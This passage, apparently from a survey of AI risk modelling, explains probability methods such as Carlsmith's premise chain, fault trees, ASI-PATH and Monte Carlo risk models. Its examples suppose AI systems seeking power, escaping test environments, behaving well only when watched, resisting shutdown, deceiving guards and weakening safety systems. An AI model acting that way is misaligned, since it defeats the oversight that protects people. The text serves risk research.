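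| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
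| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. He gives the third premise only 40%, partly because developers will be looking for deception and ordinary tests should reveal many problems. He gives the fifth 40% because a disaster costing $1 trillion, about as much as six Hurricane Katrinas, would fall far short of ending human power and might frighten governments into acting.

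In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%. Fairly small increases in the probabilities of the premises can have this effect. For example, raising the first five to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% would double the original total. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

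The chain is more useful for finding where people disagree. Twelve reviewers of the report gave totals from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The reviewer with the lowest total gave APS systems a probability of 75%, higher than Carlsmith's, but gave the third premise 0.1% and the fifth 0.5%. Evidence about how hard it is to build systems that don't seek power might therefore settle that disagreement, but better forecasts of AI progress would not.

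Superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report in 2022 and 2023 put the overall probability at 1%. They gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith did to the first three premises (80%, 90% and 58%) and much lower ones to the last three (25%, 5% and 40%). They expected powerful AI to be built and to be difficult to align, but also expected people to contain the damage. Their 40% for the last premise reflects a different kind of disagreement, because whether a world run by AI would be a catastrophe is largely a question of values.

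The 5% covers only catastrophes caused by AI systems seeking power. Other catastrophes could happen even if one of the premises is false. If alignment turned out to be easy, a dictator could use obedient AI to hold power forever. Carlsmith leaves such cases out on purpose, so his total is not a P(doom). He also describes it as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking, because some power-seeking catastrophes would not fit every premise. For example, somebody might build an APS system out of curiosity, without strong incentives. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for these cases.

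### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the opposite end. They ask how humanity might survive, and find four main ways.

| Survival story | Why humanity survives | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Science never gets as far as extremely powerful AI | Progress has been fast and well funded |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Each country and company gains by continuing |
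| Alignment | Powerful AI has goals that stop it from destroying people | AI and people may compete for resources, and people plan to control AI |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | More powerful AI requires ever more reliable safeguards |

Humanity needs only one of these stories to work. The probability of destruction is therefore the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each story has a 90% chance of working given that the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 0.1<sup>4</sup>, or one in ten thousand. With 50% each, it is 6.25%, and with 10% each, about 66%. In one of the mixed cases that Cappelen and colleagues consider, the four stories have chances of 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, in the order of the table, so the probability of destruction is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6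 = 21.6%.

They write that the person who says 90% considers survival 6,561 times more likely than the person who says 10%, but 6,561 is the ratio between the two people's estimates of the chance of destruction. Their estimates of the chance of survival are 99.99% and 34%, which differ by a factor of less than three.

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least about 5%. If the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity, alignment and oversight must succeed in more than 75% of the remaining cases to keep the total risk below 5%. They think the evidence doesn't justify that much confidence. The calculation is sound, but it depends on the 80% figure and on there being no fifth way to survive. It also covers a few thousand years, during which a ban or a scientific barrier would have to hold, so a 5% risk over that period is much less alarming than a 5%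 risk by 2070.

Survival stories are supposed to reverse the burden of proof. People tend to object that stories of destruction are speculative. If they have to explain how humanity will survive, their own story may be just as speculative.

Both methods multiply probabilities, since catastrophe requires every one of Carlsmith's premises to be true in one method and every survival story to fail in the other. Cautious people give low probabilities to specific claims about the future, which lowers the estimated risk when the claims are Carlsmith's premises and raises it when they are survival stories. The table shows the resulting risk of catastrophe for four claims.

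| What the four claims are | Each claim gets 50% | Each claim gets 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to catastrophe, all of them necessary | 6.25% | 0.16% |
| Ways to survive, any one of them sufficient | 6.25% | 41% |
| Conditions for survival, all of them necessary | 93.75% | 99.84% |

A person who says 20% to everything could thus report a risk of 0.16% or 41%, depending only on which list they saw.

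The last row reflects an argument by Nate Soares, who gave Carlsmith's three-premise version of the argument a total of 77%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gives an example in which humanity needs three things to survive: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes the problem seriously. With probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith answered that the result depends mostly on whether humanity needs all three. A mediocre research culture might solve an easy problem, for instance. That seems right, and it also applies to the other two rows. Analysts have to defend the claim that the items on their list are all necessary, or that any one is sufficient, before they multiply the probabilities.

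### Whether long chains give answers that are too low

In March 2016, Eliezer Yudkowsky named the *multiple-stage fallacy*, using a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver as his example. In August 2015, Silver had listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, and had given him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets had it at 74%.

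The 25% is better evidence that the forecast was bad than Trump's victory is. A candidate who has won four difficult stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so the later stages should have had much higher probabilities. The victory alone would not show that the forecast was bad, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen.

Yudkowsky identifies three errors. People don't raise the probabilities of later stages enough after assuming the earlier ones have happened. They forget that an event can happen in more than one way. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so a critic can make anything look unlikely by listing enough stages. Soares applies this last point to Carlsmith's estimate. Someone trying to seem reasonably uncertain about each step will end up with a total near 1 in 2<sup>*n*</sup> for *n* steps, which is 1.6% for six premises and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's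 5% lies between the two, and Soares suspects that it mostly reflects the method.

An invented example shows how large the first error can be. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the world is *fragile*, and each of four steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance of happening, and an 80% chance that it is *sturdy*, and each step has a 10% chance. Judged separately, each step has a chance of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%, and multiplying four of these gives about 0.5%. But the true probability of all four is 0.2 × 0.9<sup>4</sup> + 0.8 × 0.1<sup>4</sup>, or about 13%, almost 30 times as high.

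The mistake is to ignore that each step, once it happens, makes it more likely that the world is fragile. That probability rises to 69% after the first step and 95% after the second. The correct probabilities for the four steps are therefore 26%, 65%, 86% and 90%, which multiply to the correct answer of 13%. Multiplication is accurate as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

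Yudkowsky's other example was an estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) by the software engineer Jeff Kaufman. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replies that all the probabilities in his estimate were already conditional. He admits that it is very hard to imagine three surprising events and then judge a fourth as if one had really seen the first three. But he notes that businesses often estimate what share of visitors will buy something by multiplying the shares who complete each step, and that this works much better than guessing the total. However, businesses can check those shares against thousands of real customers, which nobody can do for the steps to an AI catastrophe.

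Carlsmith anticipated much of the objection. He warns that people may treat premises as less closely related than they are, and that adding premises tends to lower the final probability. But he notes that a chain with very few premises can hide how many things have to happen. As a check, he reduced the argument to three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. This is weak evidence of consistency, since he already knew the six-premise result.

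Carlsmith's more interesting suggestion is to find the hidden factor that connects the premises and add it as a premise. In Silver's case, it might have been "Trump is a very effective campaigner", and in the invented example above, it would be "the world is fragile". For AI, Carlsmith proposes factors such as how quickly capabilities grow and how competently society responds. He also said he might revise the fifth premise, because a world in which AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage may be one in which it can do far worse.

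The superforecasters' answers also suggest that some bias is real. Multiplying their median probabilities for each premise gives about 0.2%, but their median for the whole argument was 1%. Some gap could appear even without bias, because a product of medians need not equal the median of the products. Still, anyone who decomposes a probability can check the result against a direct estimate and investigate if they differ widely.

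*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) multiplies many uncertain factors. In a section headed "Is our framework a trick?", it concedes that small answers are nearly guaranteed once readers accept that every factor is necessary, and it warns against using unconditional probabilities in the calculation. Knowing about this bias does not remove it, but readers can check whether the later probabilities rise when the earlier steps are assumed to have happened.

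The opposite bias can push an estimate up. If ten mutually exclusive routes to catastrophe each have a 2% chance and people assign each one 5%, the total rises from 20% to 50%. The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* calls this a kind of reverse multiple-stage fallacy. It observes that people seldom write out such sums and more often say that there are many ways for things to go wrong, which leaves the overestimate implicit and harder to correct.

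### From a chain to a tree

A chain of premises describes one route to catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects that multiplying one universal list of factors, such as capability, autonomy and access, hides the differences between mechanisms. For example, an AI system used by a terrorist may need no autonomy. Analysts can address this by giving each route its own branch.

A fault tree starts from an unwanted *top event* and works back to the combinations of failures that would produce it. An AND gate means that everything below it must happen, and an OR gate means that any one thing below it is enough. If the failures are independent, analysts multiply the probabilities at an AND gate. At an OR gate, they calculate the chance that at least one failure happens:

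1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) × ...

Suppose a dangerous AI system causes a disaster if safety testing misses it AND either monitoring OR the shutdown procedure fails. If each of the three safeguards independently has a 10% chance of failing, the chance that monitoring or shutdown fails (the OR gate) is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%, and the chance of disaster (the AND gate) is 0.1 × 0.19 = 1.9%.

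Even without numbers, the tree shows two *minimal cut sets*, the engineering term for the smallest sets of failures sufficient for disaster. In one, testing and monitoring both fail, and in the other, testing and shutdown both fail. Testing appears in both sets, so it is the best safeguard to improve. Halving its failure rate cuts the risk to 0.95%, while halving the failure rate of monitoring cuts it only to 1.45%.

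An *event tree* instead starts with one event and branches forwards at each safeguard, depending on whether the safeguard works. Suppose an AI agent escapes from its test environment, monitoring has an 80% chance of noticing in time, and staff then have a 90% chance of stopping it. The agent is stopped in 72% of cases, noticed but not stopped in 8%, and never noticed in 20%. Engineers often use both diagrams, with a fault tree to find the causes of a failure and an event tree to follow its consequences.

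*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the US nuclear regulator's 1975 Reactor Safety Study as the first large-scale use of the two methods to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex system. Fault trees are still used for AI, and *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) recommends them for tracing harms to their sources.

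### The ASI-PATH model

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree called ASI-PATH. It covers AI that improves itself repeatedly, starting from a *seed AI* that people build. The top event is a major global catastrophe caused by an artificial superintelligence (ASI). For this to occur, the ASI must gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough power to dominate the world completely, and then act unsafely.

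Each of these two branches has three conditions joined by an AND gate, so the catastrophe requires all six.

| The ASI gains a decisive advantage | The ASI acts unsafely |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible | Human attempts to make its goals safe fail |
| People create a seed AI | The AI does not make its own goals safe |
| Containment fails | Nothing deters it from acting unsafely |

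Further down, OR gates show the different ways a condition could come about. People might create a seed AI by designing something new or by copying a human brain in software. The brain-copying branch contains another AND gate, because engineers would have to scan a brain, translate the scan into a digital model and run it. Most branches also have an "other" box for possibilities that nobody has named. The emphasis on brain copying now looks dated, and language models have no box of their own, though they would fit under general AI or systems specialised in improving AI.

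The tree includes the people who build the AI as well as the AI itself. Containment may fail because an ASI tricks its guards, or because developers never tried to contain it, thought containment was useless, or wanted it to gain an advantage. Its goals may be unsafe for five reasons: nobody tried to make them safe, the theory was wrong, engineers implemented it badly, an adversary (possibly a rogue team member) interfered, or something else went wrong. Carlsmith's premises cover some of the same ground, but they do not distinguish a developer who skipped a safety measure from one who got it wrong, although these failures call for different remedies.

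Barrett and Baum also attach possible interventions to the tree, with arrows to the events that each might influence.

| Intervention | What it might influence |
|---|---|
| Boards that review risky research | Each way of creating a seed AI, and whether developers use containment |
| Enhancing human abilities | The limits on a gradual takeoff, in which people still have time to react |
| Confining the AI, or using other AIs to restrain it | Whether an ASI escapes containment |
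| Encouraging safety research | 30 separate ways in which attempts to make its goals safe could fail |

Each event has its own arrow because an intervention may work better on one event than on another. For example, a review board might easily find a large project to imitate the brain but would have more trouble stopping an AI that emerged from networks already in use.

Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities because they consider many of them too uncertain. In some places they are also unsure which gate to draw, and they mark one "AND/OR?". This gate covers four kinds of safety measure that developers might build into a seed AI, such as safe goals and goals that stay the same as it improves. If any one measure is enough to prevent disaster, disaster requires all four to fail, which calls for an AND gate. If all four are needed, a single failure is enough to cause disaster, which calls for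 an OR gate.

If each measure independently had a 10% chance of failing, the AND gate would give a failure probability of 0.01% and the OR gate 34%. Better estimates of the four probabilities would not correct for choosing the wrong gate. The choice of gate is also a problem in their account of containment. They first write that containment fails if *either* the limits on self-improvement *or* the containment of the finished ASI fails, but then explain that an ASI gains its advantage only if *both* fail. The second version makes more sense, because a seed AI that never becomes superintelligent leaves no ASI to contain.

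The probability also depends on the choice of top event. Barrett and Baum assume for this model that the existence of an all-powerful ASI is not in itself a catastrophe, so permanent disempowerment alone would not count as one. To include it, an analyst could remove the whole branch about unsafe actions, leaving three conditions instead of six. The probability would then be the same or higher.

### When safeguards fail together

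Most of the calculations above assume that failures are independent. Suppose a dangerous AI system can cause a catastrophe only if three safeguards all fail: testing before release, monitoring afterwards, and a shutdown procedure. If each fails 10% of the time and the failures are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

A common cause is one condition that makes several safeguards fail together. The AI might recognise when people are testing or watching it and behave well until it can no longer be stopped. A company in a hurry to beat a rival might cut the budget for all three. Suppose such a condition exists 5% of the time and always defeats all three safeguards. To keep each safeguard's overall failure rate at 10%, its failure rate *q* when the condition is absent must satisfy:

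0.05 + 0.95 × *q* = 0.10

This gives *q* ≈ 0.053. The probability that all three fail is then:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.0501

The risk is about 50 times as high as before, although no safeguard has become less reliable. Even a common cause present only 1% of the time would raise the risk to about 1.1%, more than ten times what it would be if the safeguards failed independently.

The common cause also changes which improvements are worthwhile. If failures are independent, a fourth safeguard with the same 10% failure rate cuts the risk from 0.1% to 0.01%. With the 5% common cause, a fourth safeguard that is vulnerable to it leaves the risk at almost exactly 5%, whereas halving the chance of the common cause nearly halves the risk. A company may therefore reduce the risk far more by finding a check the AI cannot recognise than by adding more monitoring of the same kind.

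Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal a common cause of failure. In 1,000 trials, each of the three would fail about 100 times with or without a common cause. But all three would fail in the same trial about once if their failures were independent, and about 50 times with the common cause. Developers therefore have to test their safeguards together, under conditions that could plausibly defeat all of them.

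The survival stories have the same weakness. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on whether the "holes" in each layer of safety are independent, and they argue that the challenges to the four stories are separate. This is doubtful for at least three of them, because competition between countries would make a ban harder to agree on, leave less time for alignment and tempt developers to weaken oversight. Their formula allows for this by using the chance that each story fails given that the earlier ones have failed, but a person who enters 50% for all four stories has probably not taken those earlier failures into account.

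Review boards in ASI-PATH could become a common cause too. A board that influences many branches can reduce the risk in all of them, but if the government abolishes it or an industry captures it, the risk rises in every branch at once.

### Feedback, timing and failures nobody listed

In an ordinary fault tree, making a safeguard more reliable never increases the probability of the top event. Cappelen and colleagues describe a case in which a safeguard's success at one point increases the danger at another. In 2030, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Nobody is alarmed, so development continues, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, governments might have banned further research in time. The example does not justify allowing such disasters, and they do not claim that it does.

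Feedback can also reduce the danger. Carlsmith expects serious failures to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements, which would change the probability of the next failure. The branches of a fault tree lead only from causes to the top event, so the tree cannot represent an outcome that changes its own causes. Such feedback is central to STPA.

Fault trees also contain little information about time. An AND gate shows that two failures must both occur, but not in which order or how far apart. Monitoring that detects 90% of escapes within a day is too slow if an AI can do irreversible damage in an hour. Timing can also make some branches more likely and others less likely. Barrett and Baum suggest that an early seed AI might be easier to contain because worse hardware would slow its improvement, but people would also have had less time to learn how to make its goals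 safe. An analyst could build separate trees for early and late arrival, but would then have to estimate every probability twice.

Some dangers develop across several generations of AI. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's safety case for one of its models, which is a structured argument that the model is safe enough to use. The reviewers describe how a model already in use might weaken the company's safety systems, either deliberately or because staff relied on it too much. A later model could then exploit the weakness. An analyst who drew a fault tree only for the later model would assume that its safeguards were sound.

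The last omission is the hardest to repair. Fault trees work well for reactors because engineers know the parts and most of the ways they break. Jackson and colleagues argue that general-purpose AI does not meet this condition, since it operates in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. ASI-PATH has "other" boxes for anything it may have missed, but nobody knows what probability to put in them. In the first version of Kaufman's cryonics estimate, the "other" categories added up to a 75% chance of failure, simply because there were so many of them.

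A better check is to have someone else draw the tree. The reviewers of the DeepMind safety case recommend that outsiders independently analyse the routes to severe harm and compare their analysis with the developer's. The reviewers looked in particular for routes that did not require the abilities the developer had tested for, because such a route would undermine the safety case.

Comparing two lists of routes can give a rough idea of how many both have missed. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, from the share of animals in a second catch that were also in the first. Suppose a developer lists 20 routes and outside reviewers list 15, of which 10 are also on the developer's list. The developer found two thirds of the reviewers' routes. If it also found two thirds of all routes, there are about 30 in total. The two lists together contain 25, so about five are missing from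 both. This estimate assumes that the two groups search independently. If they have read the same papers and think of the same dangers, their lists will overlap more and the estimate of missing routes will be too low.

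## Risk models with probability distributions

In probabilistic risk assessment, engineers model a system's accident sequences to estimate how often and how badly it fails. They start with fault trees and event trees, add data on how often each part breaks, and replace uncertain numbers with *probability distributions*, which show how likely each possible value is. The practice became prominent during the Apollo space programme and spread to nuclear power and chemical plants.

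This kind of assessment can support an enforceable limit. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, give the example of US aviation rules, which require that failures that would prevent an aircraft from landing safely happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. By contrast, AI companies mostly set limits on what their systems can do, not on how likely those systems are to cause harm.

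### Why reactor methods do not transfer directly

Engineers assess a power grid by listing its generators, transformers and breakers, working out how they connect, and combining their failure rates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, by Wisakanto and colleagues, explains why this method does not work for modern AI. Nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. Developers keep changing it through further training and new releases, and an advanced system might change itself. Unlike grid equipment, it might also find ways around its safeguards.

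Reactor assessments depend on engineers being able to list in advance nearly all the ways a system might fail. Analysts can't do this for AI. The failures they miss usually make the risk look too small, and better data on the listed failures can't correct this. An engineer who doesn't know how often a valve sticks can give it a wide range of probabilities, but leaving out a failure nobody has thought of has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero.

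Four recent proposals keep the engineering approach but try to cope with incomplete lists and scarce data.

### Searching for hazards from both ends

Wisakanto and colleagues start from an AI system's characteristics, which they call *aspects*, instead of a list of failures. They sort aspects into capabilities (what the system can do), domain knowledge (what it knows), affordances (what its surroundings let it do, such as use the internet) and impact domains (the parts of the world it could harm). Assessors go through these aspects and ask how each could lead to harm, alone or with others. They consider harm from incompetence as well as competence. For example, a system that is good at hacking might break into a power company, and one that is bad at judging consequences might cut off the electricity by mistake.

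Assessors then trace pathways both forwards and backwards, since each direction can reveal some that the other misses. Working forwards, they might start with a system that can write and run code unattended and ask what damage could follow. Working backwards, they might start with a national blackout and ask which abilities, knowledge and access an AI would need to cause one.

An index of aspects can help assessors find dangers that nobody has named, but using it takes a lot of work. Fifty aspects would form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Murray and colleagues call the resulting choice of scenarios potentially overwhelming. The index also can't include an ability that nobody has imagined, so Wisakanto and colleagues recommend leaving a generous margin for unforeseen risks.

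Assessors estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, because the evidence is too weak for precise probabilities. According to Murray and colleagues, the framework estimates likelihood with this formula:

P(harm) = P(the capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, given that it exists) × P(harm occurs, given misuse)

Suppose an assessor chooses bands of 10–100%, 1–10% and 0.1–1%. Multiplying them gives a probability of harm between one in a million and one in a thousand. The assessor can use this range to rank the scenario below one with a 10% chance of harm, but not to tell whether a new safeguard has halved the risk.

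Choosing a band for the capability itself is difficult. Tests can show that a system has an ability, but it may also have abilities that tests fail to bring out. An assessor who relies only on test results will therefore tend to set the band too low. The framework requires assessors to record their evidence and assumptions alongside each estimate, so outsiders can at least challenge the choice.

### Six steps to an estimate of damage

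Murray and colleagues, from the AI risk-management organisation SaferAI, model a few scenarios in much more detail. They calculate risk by multiplying the frequency of attempts, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the harm from each success. They developed the method for cyberattacks by people using AI, and measure the harm in dollars.

Analysts begin by choosing scenarios. They combine types of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states, with types of target and methods of attack. This gives 560 combinations for cyberattacks, which they reduce by considering past incidents, plausibility and the ways AI might help. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to nine scenarios.

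They then divide each scenario into *parameters* for experts to estimate: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance of completing each step of the attack, and the damage. More detail makes each parameter easier to estimate and shows which step is hardest for attackers. But experts may imagine different ways of carrying out a narrow step, and their combined answers might describe an attack that makes no sense.

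The third step is to estimate the risk without AI, using incident records and historical rates. Suppose 100 criminal groups each make four attempts a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The expected damage is 100 × 4 × 0.01 × $5 million, or $20 million a year. The team tested whether reviewers would notice bad estimates by giving one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, after falsifying three of them and their explanations. The expert objected to all three. The test involved only one person, in a field with many past attacks to learn from.

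To connect the model to AI systems, analysts next choose an indicator for each parameter. They normally use a benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks, and rank its tasks by difficulty. In the fifth step, experts estimate each parameter for an AI that can solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. For example, they might estimate the chance that a criminal group with such an AI could develop a particular kind of malicious software. They do this for about five difficulty levels, and analysts fill in the values between them.

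The uplift study consulted nine cybersecurity experts using a version of the Delphi method. One scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so the team also prompted a language model to answer as five different specialists.

Suppose a certain AI raises the number of groups from 100 to 120, the attempts per group from four to six, and the success rate to 2%. The expected damage becomes $72 million a year. No parameter has more than doubled, but the damage is 3.6 times as high. The additional $52 million is the *uplift*, the risk that AI adds.

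In the last step, analysts combine the uncertainty in all the parameters. For each one, experts have given a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. Analysts fit a distribution to these answers. For probabilities they use a Beta distribution, which can take many shapes but always stays between 0 and 1. For quantities such as the number of attackers they use a PERT distribution, which has this mean:

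(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

If the distribution runs from 10 to 500 attackers and the most likely number is 60, the mean is 125. An analyst who used only the most likely number would underestimate the expected number of attackers by about half.

A computer then combines the distributions by *Monte Carlo simulation*. It draws one value for each parameter, calculates the expected damage, and repeats the process many times. The results form a distribution of expected damage, which lets analysts say, for instance, that they are 90% confident it exceeds $1 billion a year.

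### Propagating uncertainty through three steps

An invented example shows how the draws affect the result. In it, an AI system causes a disaster if it escapes its test environment, avoids detection and then resists shutdown. Three experts estimate the chance of each step, assuming the earlier steps have happened. The optimist says 5% for every step, the moderate says 20% and the pessimist says 50%.

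Multiplying the moderate's three answers gives 0.8%. A simulation that picks an expert at random for each step has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 equally likely combinations, with results from 0.0125% to 12.5%. Murray and colleagues instead take all the values in each run from the same expert. In this example, that leaves only three possible results: 0.0125%, 0.8% and 12.5%.

| How the simulation picks experts | Median result | Mean result | Share of results at 5% or above |
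|---|---|---|---|
| A new expert for each step | 0.5% | 1.6% | 15% |
| The same expert for all three steps | 0.8% | 4.4% | 33% |

Using the same expert's estimates for every step gives a mean almost three times as high as picking a new expert for each step, although the individual estimates are the same. Picking a new expert each time often combines one person's pessimism about escape with another's optimism about shutdown, which produces a scenario that none of the experts expects. Keeping each expert's answers together makes more sense if the experts differ on every step because they hold different general beliefs, such as how capable AI will be.

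Parameters can also depend on each other in ways that this method misses. More criminals would probably attempt attacks if more attacks succeeded, but Murray and colleagues do not model this link. Similarly, an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Jackson and colleagues report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that most current models treat parameters as independent, and that this is rarely justified.

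The number of possible correlations grows much faster than the number of parameters. A model with *n* parameters has *n* × (*n* − 1) / 2 pairs, so 5 parameters have 10 pairs, 10 have 45, and 20 have 190. With little data, estimating 45 correlations could add more error than it removes. This is a good reason to keep models small, even though small models leave out more of the world.

### Bayesian networks for risk thresholds

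A Bayesian network can represent dependence without a separate estimate for every pair of variables. It is a diagram in which variables, called *nodes*, are joined by arrows from each variable to those it directly influences. The nodes that point to a given node are its *parents*. Analysts provide probabilities for the nodes without parents. For every other node, they provide a table that gives the node's probabilities under each combination of its parents' states. For instance, an AI's ability to recognise tests could be a node with arrows to testing, monitoring and shutdown, to represent a common cause of failure in all three.

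*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) proposes using these networks to judge when the cyber risk from an AI system becomes intolerable. Companies usually describe this point in words, such as a "meaningful uplift" to an attacker's abilities. Analysts would break such a description into measurable variables, give each a few possible states, connect the variables with arrows and fill in the probabilities. The network would then give the probability that the risk is low, medium, high or intolerable.

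Jackson and colleagues illustrate the idea with phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to obtain passwords or other information. They draw a network in which AI's skill with language and the quality of email filters influence whether an employee opens a malicious email. They collect evidence that could go into a full numerical model but do not build one. In one experiment, 54% of people clicked links in messages from an automated AI system. The rate was about the same for messages from human experts and 12% for ordinary phishing.

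These figures are enough for an example with two nodes. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that an attacker's AI writes at expert level. The chance that a target clicks is then 0.5 × 54% + 0.5 × 12% = 33%. If new tests raise the probability of expert-level writing to 90%, the chance of a click rises to about 50%. The calculation also works backwards. If the analyst starts again from 50% and learns that a target has clicked, the probability that the AI writes at expert level rises to 27 / 33, or about 82%.

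Analysts can also vary one node at a time to see which most affects the final risk. This could help a company decide whether to improve its filters or restrict its AI. Jackson and colleagues stress that statistics can't determine where to set the limit for intolerable risk, which is a question for society.

When data are scarce, analysts can start the network with an expert's estimate and count it as a certain number of imaginary cases. Suppose an expert puts the probability of success at 20%, and analysts count this as ten cases, two of them successes. If ten real attempts then produce six successes, the combined estimate is 8 / 20, or 40%. For a catastrophe that has never happened, there are no real cases to use to correct the expert's estimate. Analysts can still update the network with indirect evidence, such as test results, but experts must also judge how strongly that evidence bears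 on the catastrophe.

Large networks also need large tables. If every variable has two states, a node with three parents needs 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 probabilities, and one with ten parents needs 1,024.

A further limitation is that the arrows must never form a loop. The network calculates the probability of a complete situation by multiplying the probabilities of its nodes:

P(all nodes) = P(node 1, given its parents) × P(node 2, given its parents) × ...

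The calculation has to start with nodes that have no parents and work along the arrows. If better attacks lead to better defences, which in turn change the attacks, each variable is a parent of the other and neither can be calculated first.

Analysts can avoid the loop by creating a separate node for each variable in each period. Attacks in January then influence defences in February, which influence attacks in March. But ten variables over twelve months require 120 nodes. Analysts could save work by using the same probabilities every month, but this assumes that the relationships between the variables stay the same, which is doubtful when AI is speeding up AI research.

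### Pricing catastrophes that have not happened

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose that institutions keep imagining new catastrophes and estimating the losses they would cause, to make the list of possible catastrophes more complete. They distinguish catastrophes that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has yet imagined. Analysts who study only past losses tend to assume that nothing worse can happen.

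In each round, one team writes a detailed account of who does what in an AI catastrophe. A useful account also includes a point where a different action would have prevented the disaster. Insurance underwriters then estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. An agency combines their estimates with those for real events, publishes the result and begins another round. The US government already does something similar by asking insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks.

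Keeping the writers and underwriters separate should reduce the danger that a vivid story will seem more likely than it is. The underwriters can give even a frightening story a probability close to zero. But they have to read the story first, so its vividness may still influence their estimates.

The mathematical model describes losses as a gradual drift, partly random, interrupted by sudden catastrophes. Carpenter and colleagues concentrate on the catastrophes, which follow a *compound Poisson process*. Catastrophes arrive at random at an average rate of λ per year, and each causes a random loss *Z*. If *N* of them occur in *t* years, the total loss is:

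*J* = *Z*<sub>1</sub> + *Z*<sub>2</sub> + ... + *Z*<sub>*N*</sub>

The expected total is λ × ξ × *t*, where ξ is the mean loss per catastrophe. For events that have happened, analysts estimate λ by dividing the number of events by the number of years, and ξ by averaging the losses. For imagined events, they use the underwriters' estimates. The *process-knowable risk estimate* adds the two kinds together:

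expected annual loss from catastrophes = λ<sub>past</sub> × ξ<sub>past</sub> + λ<sub>imagined</sub> × ξ<sub>imagined</sub>

Suppose three AI accidents in ten years cost an average of $2 billion each. The expected annual loss based on past events is 0.3 × $2 billion, or $0.6 billion. Underwriters then judge that an imagined catastrophe costing $500 billion would happen once a century on average, which adds $5 billion to the expected annual loss. The combined estimate of $5.6 billion is more than nine times the estimate from past losses alone.

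Carpenter and colleagues also consider an analyst who does not speculate systematically but has a probability π of noticing an imagined risk anyway. On average, this analyst's estimate is lower than the process-knowable one by (1 − π) × λ<sub>imagined</sub> × ξ<sub>imagined</sub>. If π is 20%, the shortfall is $4 billion a year.

The formula measures this shortfall against the process-knowable estimate, not the true risk. If the imagined catastrophe would really happen only once in 10,000 years, the true expected loss from both kinds of event would be $0.65 billion a year, and an analyst who looked only at past accidents would be much closer to it than the underwriters. Carpenter and colleagues allow for random errors in the underwriters' loss estimates, but assume in that part of the model that the errors average out to zero. They discuss overanxious underwriters separately. The mathematics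 therefore shows how much, if the underwriters are roughly right, an analyst misses by not speculating, but it is not evidence that they are right.

Unlike an earthquake, a misaligned AI might respond to published accounts by avoiding the plans they describe and choosing one that people have not imagined. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some of the accounts secret, although this would make it harder for analysts to share what they learn.

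### From cyberattacks to superintelligence

These proposals have mostly been applied to misuse, especially cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues have tested their method in depth only on cyberattacks, Jackson and colleagues use phishing, and Carpenter and colleagues' AI example also has a human attacker. Wisakanto and colleagues include strategic deception by AI among their hazards, but their formula for likelihood still has a term for misuse.

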